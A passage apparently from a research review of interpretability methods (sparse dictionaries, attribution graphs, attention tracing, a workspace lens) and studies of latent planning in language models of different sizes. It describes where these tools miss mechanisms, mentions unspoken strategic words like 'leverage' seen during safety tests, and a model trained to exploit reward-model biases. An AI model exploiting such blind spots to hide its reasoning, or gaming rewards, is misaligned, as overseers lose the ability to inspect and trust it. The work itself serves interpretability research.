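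Some of the error, and some of what dictionaries do represent, is an artifact. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when researchers trained a second dictionary on GPT-2 from a different random start, 47 of the 50 most important features in the first had no match in the second, whereas about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had none. The important features together reconstructed the dominant direction, and their other effects canceled out. Removing one feature broke the cancellation and harmed the model, so the feature looked important. In every affected model, at least 73% of the top features had a match when researchers removed the dominant direction before training the dictionaries.

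The training objective also limits what a dictionary can represent. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no feature is active only when another is. Such a dictionary can't have one feature for text in a certain code and another for letters in that code, so it splits the general feature into more specific ones. Goals and subgoals often have this structure, since a subgoal matters only while the goal does. A dictionary might therefore split a plan into specific features that look like unrelated heuristics, even with no reconstruction error. Dorrell doesn't discuss plans, and nobody has shown that this happens to them.

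The remaining possibility is that sparse features cannot express some of the computation. The half-built features in the grammar circuit may be an example, but they have other explanations. The "workspace" that Gurnee and colleagues describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is also relevant. It is a set of representations in Claude models that a model can put into words and reason with. When the researchers split the representation of a concept such as soccer into a workspace component and a remainder, the workspace component held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

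A component this small could fall within the reconstruction error of a typical dictionary, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether it does. They did find that only a small fraction of dictionary features align with the workspace, and that the others mostly represent syntax and similar bookkeeping. Their method doesn't depend on a sparse dictionary, and during safety tests it found words such as "leverage" in a model's activity that the model had not written. This is evidence of unspoken strategic content, although a word in the workspace doesn't show that the model compared several plans.

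None of these studies reports planning or search in the reconstruction error. None of them specifically tested for it either.

### Whether sparsity favors detectors

There is a theoretical reason to think that a sparsity penalty favors features that detect simple patterns. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider activity with two parts. One is a cue along a single direction, such as the word "wait" in a passage of reasoning. The other is spread over many directions and varies with how the reasoning goes.

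Suppose the two parts are equally strong. The cue has strength 1, and the other part is spread over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. If each direction has its own feature, an L1 penalty reduces every feature's strength by a fixed amount, say 0.3, and sets it to zero if it would become negative. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, or 49% of its squared size. The other part's strength falls to zero in almost every direction, and by Ma and colleagues' theorem, less than 0.3% of its squared size survives. The dictionary loses nearly all of the other part even though it has the right features to represent it.

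Ma and colleagues then looked for the effect in six open language models. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into ordinary text, and between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. They tested 248 of the remaining features using another language model, which wrote text in the style of reasoning but with no reasoning in it, and paraphrased real reasoning in a different style. None of the 248 tracked reasoning independently of style. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" whether or not any reasoning followed.

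These features show how a dictionary can make reasoning look like a collection of word detectors. However, the test was strict because it required a single feature to track reasoning in general. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could combine a verbal cue with something deeper. Their theorem also assumes that the interesting part of the activity is spread thinly over many directions, which may not be true of search. In the Sokoban network, individual channels clearly represented planned moves, and a dictionary might well capture such representations. Lindsey and colleagues used sparse features to find a language model planning a rhyme in advance, so the method doesn't always miss planning.

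An unexplained remainder is not evidence for any particular content, and its size is a poor guide to how far it biases the count. Suppose a model contains equal numbers of heuristics and search mechanisms, and its dictionaries miss 30% of the heuristics and 60% of the search mechanisms. Heuristics would then make up about 64% of the visible mechanisms, a noticeable but modest bias. To reach the 89% in the earlier example, the dictionaries would have to miss about 91% of the search mechanisms and still only 30% of the heuristics. Ma and colleagues' theorem shows how an imbalance that large could arise, but only if search is spread as thinly as their model assumes.

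## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku: what partial circuits leave out

A sparse dictionary can show which features are active while a language model reads a prompt, but not how those features lead to an answer. Researchers at Anthropic trace that process with attribution graphs, which they used to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. The graphs are incomplete, but the researchers have measured some of the gaps, so we can ask whether the missing parts are the ones the model would need to perform a search.

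### How researchers build a graph

Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that approximates all of a model's MLP layers. Each feature responds to the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token, and its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%. A similar transcoder for a smaller 18-layer research model has 10 million features and an error of 11.5%.

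If the features replace the MLPs without correction, errors build up from layer to layer. In the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded prompts the model got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back each layer's reconstruction error as a fixed quantity. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one, at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features reach the answer in the same way.

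An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely outputs. With attention frozen, the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each arrow represents one contribution. Arrows lead out of error nodes but never into them, because the dictionary doesn't capture how an error arose.

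Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They rank nodes by their influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. If feature A supplies half of the input to feature B, and B supplies 40% of the input to the output, this path gives A an influence of 20%. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which usually leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows.

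The researchers then group similar features by hand. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for every kind of mechanism they wanted to show.

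### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, with arrows running directly from Dallas to Austin.

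The researchers tested the longer route by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it wrote something that wasn't a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, took the features for California from that run, and substituted them for the Texas features. The model then answered "Sacramento".

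The longer route consists of one association feeding another, and neither route is a search, since the model never compares Texas with other states. But a partial graph could mislead, because a researcher who saw only the direct arrows would conclude that the model had memorized the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes operating in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated, so finding a heuristic that leads to the right answer does not rule out a more complex mechanism that also leads to it.

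### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely. Even on those prompts, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error. In a representative graph from the research model, for "Examiner interviews are available via" followed by "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61.

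The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because gaps accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features or tokens, researchers can trace 64% of the influence back through two steps and only 51% through three. Using a separate transcoder for each layer makes paths longer. For the same prompt, this lowered the replacement score to 0.37, although completeness was still 0.78.

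Pruning leaves out more. The completeness scores below are for another acronym prompt and count pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Haiku's reconstruction error is nearly twice the research model's, so its graphs may well be less complete than the research model's graphs. The simplified diagrams that most readers see contain only part of a pruned graph, and the researchers chose not to score those diagrams.

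A graph also predicts what will happen if someone changes a feature. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues disabled each feature in turn and found a correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of its influence on later features and the measured effect. They then disturbed the corrected model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew over further layers, and predictions about the size of a change could become badly wrong. The graphs are therefore more reliable about what one feature does to the next than about long chains of effects, which a search would probably involve. The researchers also kept attention frozen during these tests, so the tests could not reveal errors caused by freezing it.

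### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't show why the model drew on one part of the text instead of another. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Given a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku correctly answers B. The graph traces the answer to features at option B, but doesn't show how the model chose B over A and C.

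The graphs also include only active features, but a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits the suppression that let the model answer. The researchers found this suppression by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for, since tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt.

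On some prompts, error nodes hide nearly everything. Haiku refused a malware request disguised by scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

All of these gaps can hide heuristics as well as search. The rule that completes "Aunt Sally" is very simple, and the graph leaves it out. But the gaps in attention and inactive features seem to be a particular problem for detecting search, which has to compare candidates and suppress the ones it rejects. A graph might well include the candidates while they are active, and graphs of rhyming poems do include features for more than one possible rhyme. The choice between them is harder to see. Attention is a natural way to make that choice, because positions share a fixed total amount of it, but the graph takes the resulting attention pattern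 as given. A rejected candidate does not appear in the graph at all if its feature has become inactive.

The Sokoban network chose between routes partly by suppressing one of them. If a language model did something similar, an attribution graph could show only the chosen option and the features that led to it, and the computation would look like a chain of simple rules.

The cross-layer transcoder can also make a repeated process look like a single step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder combines such repeated features into one, so the reinforcement disappears from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this would misrepresent the original model if the reinforcement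 also happens there. If a model refined its options over several layers, its graph could omit that refinement in the same way.

Cross-layer transcoders also split general features into more specific ones, as other sparse dictionaries can. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specific features.

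### Striking cases and "boring" circuits

Choosing which results to publish can have the opposite effect. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools", but they also chose examples that revealed interesting mechanisms, including planning, working backward from a goal and a simple form of knowledge about what the model knows. A graph that clearly showed a dull rule was less likely to be included. They report that a trained researcher can often spot a graph's key mechanisms within ten minutes, which makes it easy to look through many prompts and pursue the most remarkable ones.

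The researchers were also selective within each prompt. A large fraction of the active features and arrows belong to what they call "boring" circuits. In an addition problem, many features indicate only that the text involves numbers, and others make the model more likely to write a number. These features are necessary, but they don't explain which number the model writes, so the researchers mostly set them aside. In the Dallas example, they concentrated on the route through Texas and gave less attention to the shortcut.

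A striking mechanism may also account for little of the behavior. Researchers had trained one model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favored chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to this answer, although suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". Features for ordinary recipe ingredients such as herbs contributed more, which suggested that training had also produced a direct habit of recommending chocolate. Describing the answer only as the pursuit of a hidden goal would leave out most of the mechanism.

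The published record thus depends on which mechanisms researchers can trace and which they write up. In the earlier numerical example, researchers were eight times as likely to describe a given heuristic as a given search mechanism. If they were also eight times as likely to write up a described search mechanism as a described heuristic, the two biases would cancel out, but nobody knows the real ratios.

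This selection does not undermine the individual findings. Lindsey and colleagues present them as existence proofs, and they tested the mechanisms after choosing the cases. Their method also has an advantage over those in the chess and Sokoban studies, because they didn't need to guess in advance what a mechanism would look like. They report that many of the results surprised them, though they did not record their predictions beforehand. But examples chosen this way can't show what share of Haiku's computation is heuristic.

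### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap left by frozen attention, again using Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attention head at one position gives each earlier position a score. If *q* is the activity at the position doing the attending and *k* is the activity at the earlier position, the score is

*q*ᵀ*Wk*,

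where *W* is a grid of the head's weights. Suppose *q* is the sum of two features, *q*₁ and *q*₂, and *k* is the sum of *k*₁ and *k*₂. The score is then the sum of four terms,

*q*₁ᵀ*Wk*₁ + *q*₁ᵀ*Wk*₂ + *q*₂ᵀ*Wk*₁ + *q*₂ᵀ*Wk*₂,

and the largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend there.

With this method, the researchers could explain "Aunt Sally". Some heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names with this feature. When the researchers removed the feature's effect on those heads, Haiku suggested common names for aunts instead.

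In the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to features that mark a correct answer. The researchers could change Haiku's choice by suppressing these features at 1945 and adding them to another option. They could not fully explain how Haiku had recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other parts of the text.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has attention heads that evaluate statements. When someone asks whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond if the stated color fits the object, and others respond if it clashes. Haiku doesn't seem to work out the banana's color first and then compare. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. This matching is a heuristic, but a search could use it to evaluate candidates, so a researcher who found only these heads would not know whether they were part of a larger process.

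The method still explains one attention score at a time. Whether a head attends to a position also depends on the scores of competing positions, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to identify the inhibitory effects that mattered. Researchers still have to inspect by hand why a head attends to one position over the others.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining what an attention head does across ordinary text, using heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small open model Gemma 3 1B. The head that selects multiple-choice answers seems to work more generally, retrieving whatever content the model has marked as relevant. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question.

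Another head attends most to the item that doesn't belong in a list. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were all in one country when one was not. At the country's name, this head attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. A single head can therefore compare several items against a criterion and pick one, though without considering actions or their consequences. On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to recognize, and Luger and colleagues only partly understand the head. Neither attention study updates the estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

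### Newer models and the workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* covers newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. It repeats important results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and includes some further analyses of Opus 4.6. Its method, the Jacobian lens, does not require frozen attention. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the model's activity that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. Researchers can use these directions to list words the model is inclined to use but has not written.

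When Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens detects "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In the same kind of test on 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are more systematic than a few selected examples, but the researchers chose the questions because they have a known middle step, so the success rates don't measure how much of a model's computation the lens can explain.

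Anthropic's summary of this research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds detail to the finding that multi-step reasoning collapses without the workspace. When the researchers removed the workspace's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller model. Anthropic concludes that a small workspace supports deliberate reasoning while most processing is automatic. If so, a researcher who examined features at random would mostly find automatic processing, and could describe each feature accurately but still miss the small part of the activity that multi-step reasoning depends on.

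However, the lens has not shown a model searching. In one test, Claude read a record of its past choices between A and B and had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the workspace. Replacing it with the other strategy reversed Claude's choice. The selected strategy therefore controlled the answer, but the test does not show whether Claude had compared the two.

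The lens also produces a list of separate words without showing how they relate, so if several options appeared, researchers could not tell from the list whether the model was comparing them. A plan might not appear clearly if no single token names its central idea, and a harmful behavior might bypass the workspace if training had reinforced it enough.

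## Planning a word ahead in models of different sizes

Rhyming poetry is one of the few ordinary writing tasks in which planning would clearly help a language model. The last word of a line has to rhyme and make sense, and if the model doesn't choose that word until it reaches the end of the line, there may be no rhyming word that fits. Researchers also know in advance where a planned word should appear, which makes rhyme a convenient test for latent planning. Their results depend on the model's size and family, and on what they count as a plan.

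### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and then picking a last word that fit.

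The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit", and the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. In the graph, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which lead the model to write "like a", and this accounts for part of the change. When the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", Haiku ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". This worked only when they changed the features at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

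This is strong evidence that Haiku planned the endings of these lines, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not have planned the line endings in the other poems, or the sparse dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words, in which case Haiku might plan nearly every rhyme. The injection experiment shows that Haiku follows a plan it is given, but not how often it forms one, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

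Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a method that turns a model's activity into written descriptions. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a simple couplet, the descriptions included a plan to end that line with "rabbit". So the finding does not depend on one model or one sparse dictionary, although a description alone doesn't show that the plan affected the line.

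### Predicting a word and planning for it

Researchers can often predict a model's later words from its current activity, but this doesn't show that the model planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the model has nothing to plan.

They therefore set two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model has planned forward. It probably hasn't planned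 backward, because it could have predicted the next word, "is", without knowing the capital.

Hanna and Ameisen applied this standard to an earlier claim that models plan the content of stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The models' sentences also did little to set up a particular animal, since many animals could be "small" and "curious".

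### "An accountant" in five sizes of model

Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion (B) parameters. In the simplest task, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The researchers used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, about three quarters of which called for "a". Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, generated the descriptions, and the researchers removed or rewrote unsuitable ones. Before each description, they placed one completed example to show the model what to do.

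All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The 0.6B and 1.7B models wrote "a" everywhere, the 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got over 80% of them right. Always writing "a" is clearly a heuristic, and a researcher who studied only the two smallest models would correctly report that they don't plan here.

In the 14B model, the description activates features for "accountant", which activate features that promote "an". To test these features, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero on sentences that a model had completed correctly. This made "an" less likely but had almost no effect on sentences that called for "a", presumably because "a" is the default and needs no planning. On sentences where a model had failed, they multiplied its planning features by five, which made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help.

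Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models contain part of the mechanism even though they often fail. They had many active planning features when they chose "an" correctly and noticeably fewer when they didn't. The two smallest models seldom had any, while the 14B model had many even when it failed. Testing only the 4B model's behavior would miss a mechanism that becomes reliable in a larger model.

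When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, changing the features for "accountant" had much less effect on "an", so most of their influence passes through later features. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that they promote "an" directly, without planning. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible in a second task, where a model reads that there were five dogs and four went away, and has to continue with "is 1" rather than "are 1". Models below 8B mostly got the verb wrong but could still do the subtraction, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog".

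Observational evidence from other models fits this account. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that a probe could predict the word after "a" or "an" from late-layer activity when a model chooses the article. The probe's five most likely words agreed with the model's own about 90% of the time.

A test in Chinese shows how a sparse dictionary can miss part of a plan. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread", and the right measure word depends on the noun. On ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the planned noun with those for another noun. The largest model then wrote the other noun's measure word in about half of cases. Yet the graphs often contained no feature for the particular measure word, and the intervention was only about half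 as effective when they froze the rest of the model's features. This suggests that later layers perform a step that the dictionary doesn't capture.

### Little preparation for a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when models completed couplets, which requires looking further ahead than choosing an article. The 14B model completed about 60% of couplets with a full rhyme. It begins the second line with little planning and seems to do most of the computation for the rhyme near the end of the line, when certain features cause it to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match.

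At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The 8B and 14B models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they do plan forward. The words before the rhyme also changed. To test whether these new words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and asked the model to supply it while they continued to boost the new rhyme. The model was about as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the new ones. By this test, the changed words did little to make the new rhyme easier to reach.

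The larger models showed hints of planning over short distances. In a minority of couplets, they had a feature for a particular word before it was due, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". Boosting such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts produced the target word in a coherent sentence that had also changed to accommodate it.

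### The same information, used by only one model

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested larger models and focused on the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a representation of "rabbit". It covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6B to 70B parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. In ordinary text, a probe predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, where the rhyme is about eight tokens away on average, a probe at the line break did much better. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe's advantage over a probe one token later grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In the other two model families, the advantage was clear only in the largest models.

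The researchers then used activation patching to see whether the models used this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced the activity at one position with activity from a run in which the same line ended in "fear" instead. If the model relied on that position, the next line should rhyme with "fear". The table gives the percentage of lines that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers replaced every layer's activity at a position.

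| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, its dependence on the last word of the first line dropped sharply around layer 30, while its dependence on the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also contain rhyme information at the line break, but they kept relying on the last word. A researcher who used only probes would have concluded that all three models plan in the same way.

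The evidence comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions of each. At layer 33 the effect ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so the 63% is a rough estimate. The contrast with the other models is much too large to be sampling error. A second method that used far more data gave the same result for the largest model in each family.

### Five attention heads that seem to do nothing alone

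Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that carry information about the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching heads in layers 27 to 45 one at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word of the first line, and patched the highest-ranked ones together. Patching the top one, two or three had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time, nearly three quarters of the effect of replacing all the activity at the best layer.

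A stricter test isolated the information that these heads carried from the last word. In this test, the five heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the full effect. Random sets of heads had no effect.

Several components can matter together even when none seems to matter alone. Suppose a model writes whichever rhyme has more support, and each of five heads supplies one unit of support for "fright". Replacing one head's output with its output from the "fear" run leaves four units against one, so the model still rhymes with "fright". Replacing all five makes it rhyme with "fear". A researcher who tested each head separately would see no change in the rhyme and might conclude that none of the heads was involved.

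Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar backup in the same model. They prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to the line break while it wrote the second line, and it still rhymed and planned well. It also did well when they instead blocked attention to the last word of the first line. When they blocked both, it could no longer do the task well.

Researchers who remove one component at a time will therefore tend to miss redundant mechanisms. They could miss search this way, as may have happened in some of the chess positions, but they also miss heuristics such as those for arithmetic, and nobody has measured which are more often redundant. Ma and Rui found the five heads because they already knew from patching whole layers that there was an effect to explain.

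### Twenty-three models that plan

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1B to 32B parameters and report implicit planning in all of them, a conclusion that sounds very different from those of the other two groups.

They steered the models. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they calculated the difference between a model's average activity at the end of lines with each rhyme, then added one and a half times that difference at a single position. They chose whichever layer and position worked best. In most of the models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the original one had without steering. When they steered a couplet about a bird's wing toward "-ight", a line ending in "where true joy will sing" became one ending in "bathed in a golden light".

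They also tested whether the earlier words in a line prepared for the rhyme. They took the second line a model had written, removed its last word, and gave it back to the model without the first line. If the model had built the line around a rhyme, it should still be more likely to supply a word with that sound. All the models did this more often than chance. Part of the effect could come from the topic, since a first line about the night may lead to a second line about light. But steered lines favored their new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favored their original one, which topic alone would not easily explain.

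### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues allow the plan to be located at the last word of the first line. Steering worked there in every model, but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B, and the two groups agree on Gemma3 27B. In the other models, steering the last word may do much the same as changing the word itself, in which case a model that looked back only when it needed a rhyme would still produce the new rhyme. Evidence from the last word therefore establishes planning only when combined with evidence that the upcoming rhyme shapes the words leading up to it.

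Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen on that question, probably in large part because their methods differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering before asking for the last word, so any preference for the rhyme had to come from the line itself. Hanna and Ameisen kept boosting the new rhyme, which could have masked a modest contribution from the earlier words. Their automatic method also found only some of the features involved in rhyming, whereas Maar and colleagues used an average difference in activity, which doesn't depend on a sparse dictionary. But a result above chance can reflect quite weak planning. Both sets of findings would make sense if these models often prepare for a rhyme over the last few words but seldom plan a whole line around it.

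The tasks differ too. Maar and colleagues also asked questions whose answers began with "a" or "an", and found that steering toward a different answer changed the article in all 23 models. They kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, so the questions were easy. Each prompt also contained one example with "a" and one with "an", whereas Hanna and Ameisen gave a single random example. Steering can also make a small model more likely to write "an" even if the model doesn't reliably write it without steering.

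Models of different sizes may also plan different things. Maar and colleagues mostly steered models toward a sound shared by many words. When they steered toward a particular word, "night" or "light", they could change its probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, may emerge in larger models.

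*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on the method and the position tested. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, changing features at the line break had no effect. But adding a feature for "around" at the last position of one prompt raised that word's probability in Gemma from almost nothing to 46%. That position comes immediately before the rhyming word, so this result shows how the model chooses its next word and doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's standard for planning. Six other methods, including a form of steering, failed to redirect Gemma's rhymes. Jacopin first took this to mean that researchers needed a sparse dictionary to see the mechanism, but later limited the claim to the six methods tested, partly because Maar and colleagues had succeeded with steering.

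### What small models can and cannot predict

These studies show that failing to find planning in a small model is weak evidence that larger ones don't plan. In the Qwen-3 family, the mechanism for choosing "an" is almost absent at 1.7B, partial at 4B and 8B, and fairly reliable at 14B. Researchers have done much of their circuit analysis on GPT-2 Small, which is about a fifth the size of the smallest Qwen-3 model.

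Planning in one large model does not show that every large model plans. Maar and colleagues could redirect rhymes at the line break in the 9B Gemma2 model, but Ma and Rui could not in the 70B Llama model. Architecture or training must matter as well as size, though nobody knows which difference is responsible. The Llama model seems to rely on looking back at the word it has to rhyme with, a method that also works in much smaller models. So a heuristic found in a small model may persist in a large one. Small models can also show early signs of planning, as the partial mechanisms in the 4B and 8B Qwen models do.

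Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan for one common task at a time, after they run out of simpler ways to improve their predictions. Ordinary training on text may also do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", its next prediction still follows the correct "an" from the training text. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more.

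This makes it risky to extrapolate from these studies to the best models of late 2026. The largest model in the three comparisons has 70B parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen's circuit analysis stops at 14B, partly because few sparse dictionaries are publicly available for larger models. Developers of the leading models generally don't publish parameter counts, so researchers can't simply extend the trend with size to them. Those models are also far more capable than any of these, and reinforcement learning plays a large part in their training. If planning keeps developing as models become more capable, results from the open models will underestimate how much the leading models plan.

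### One planned word and a choice between plans

Even the clearest of these results does not show internal search. Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same time, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as considering several possibilities. But the model could have chosen "rabbit" without working out how a line ending in either word would go. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and "rabbit" also goes with "carrot", so adding up associations might be enough to favor it.

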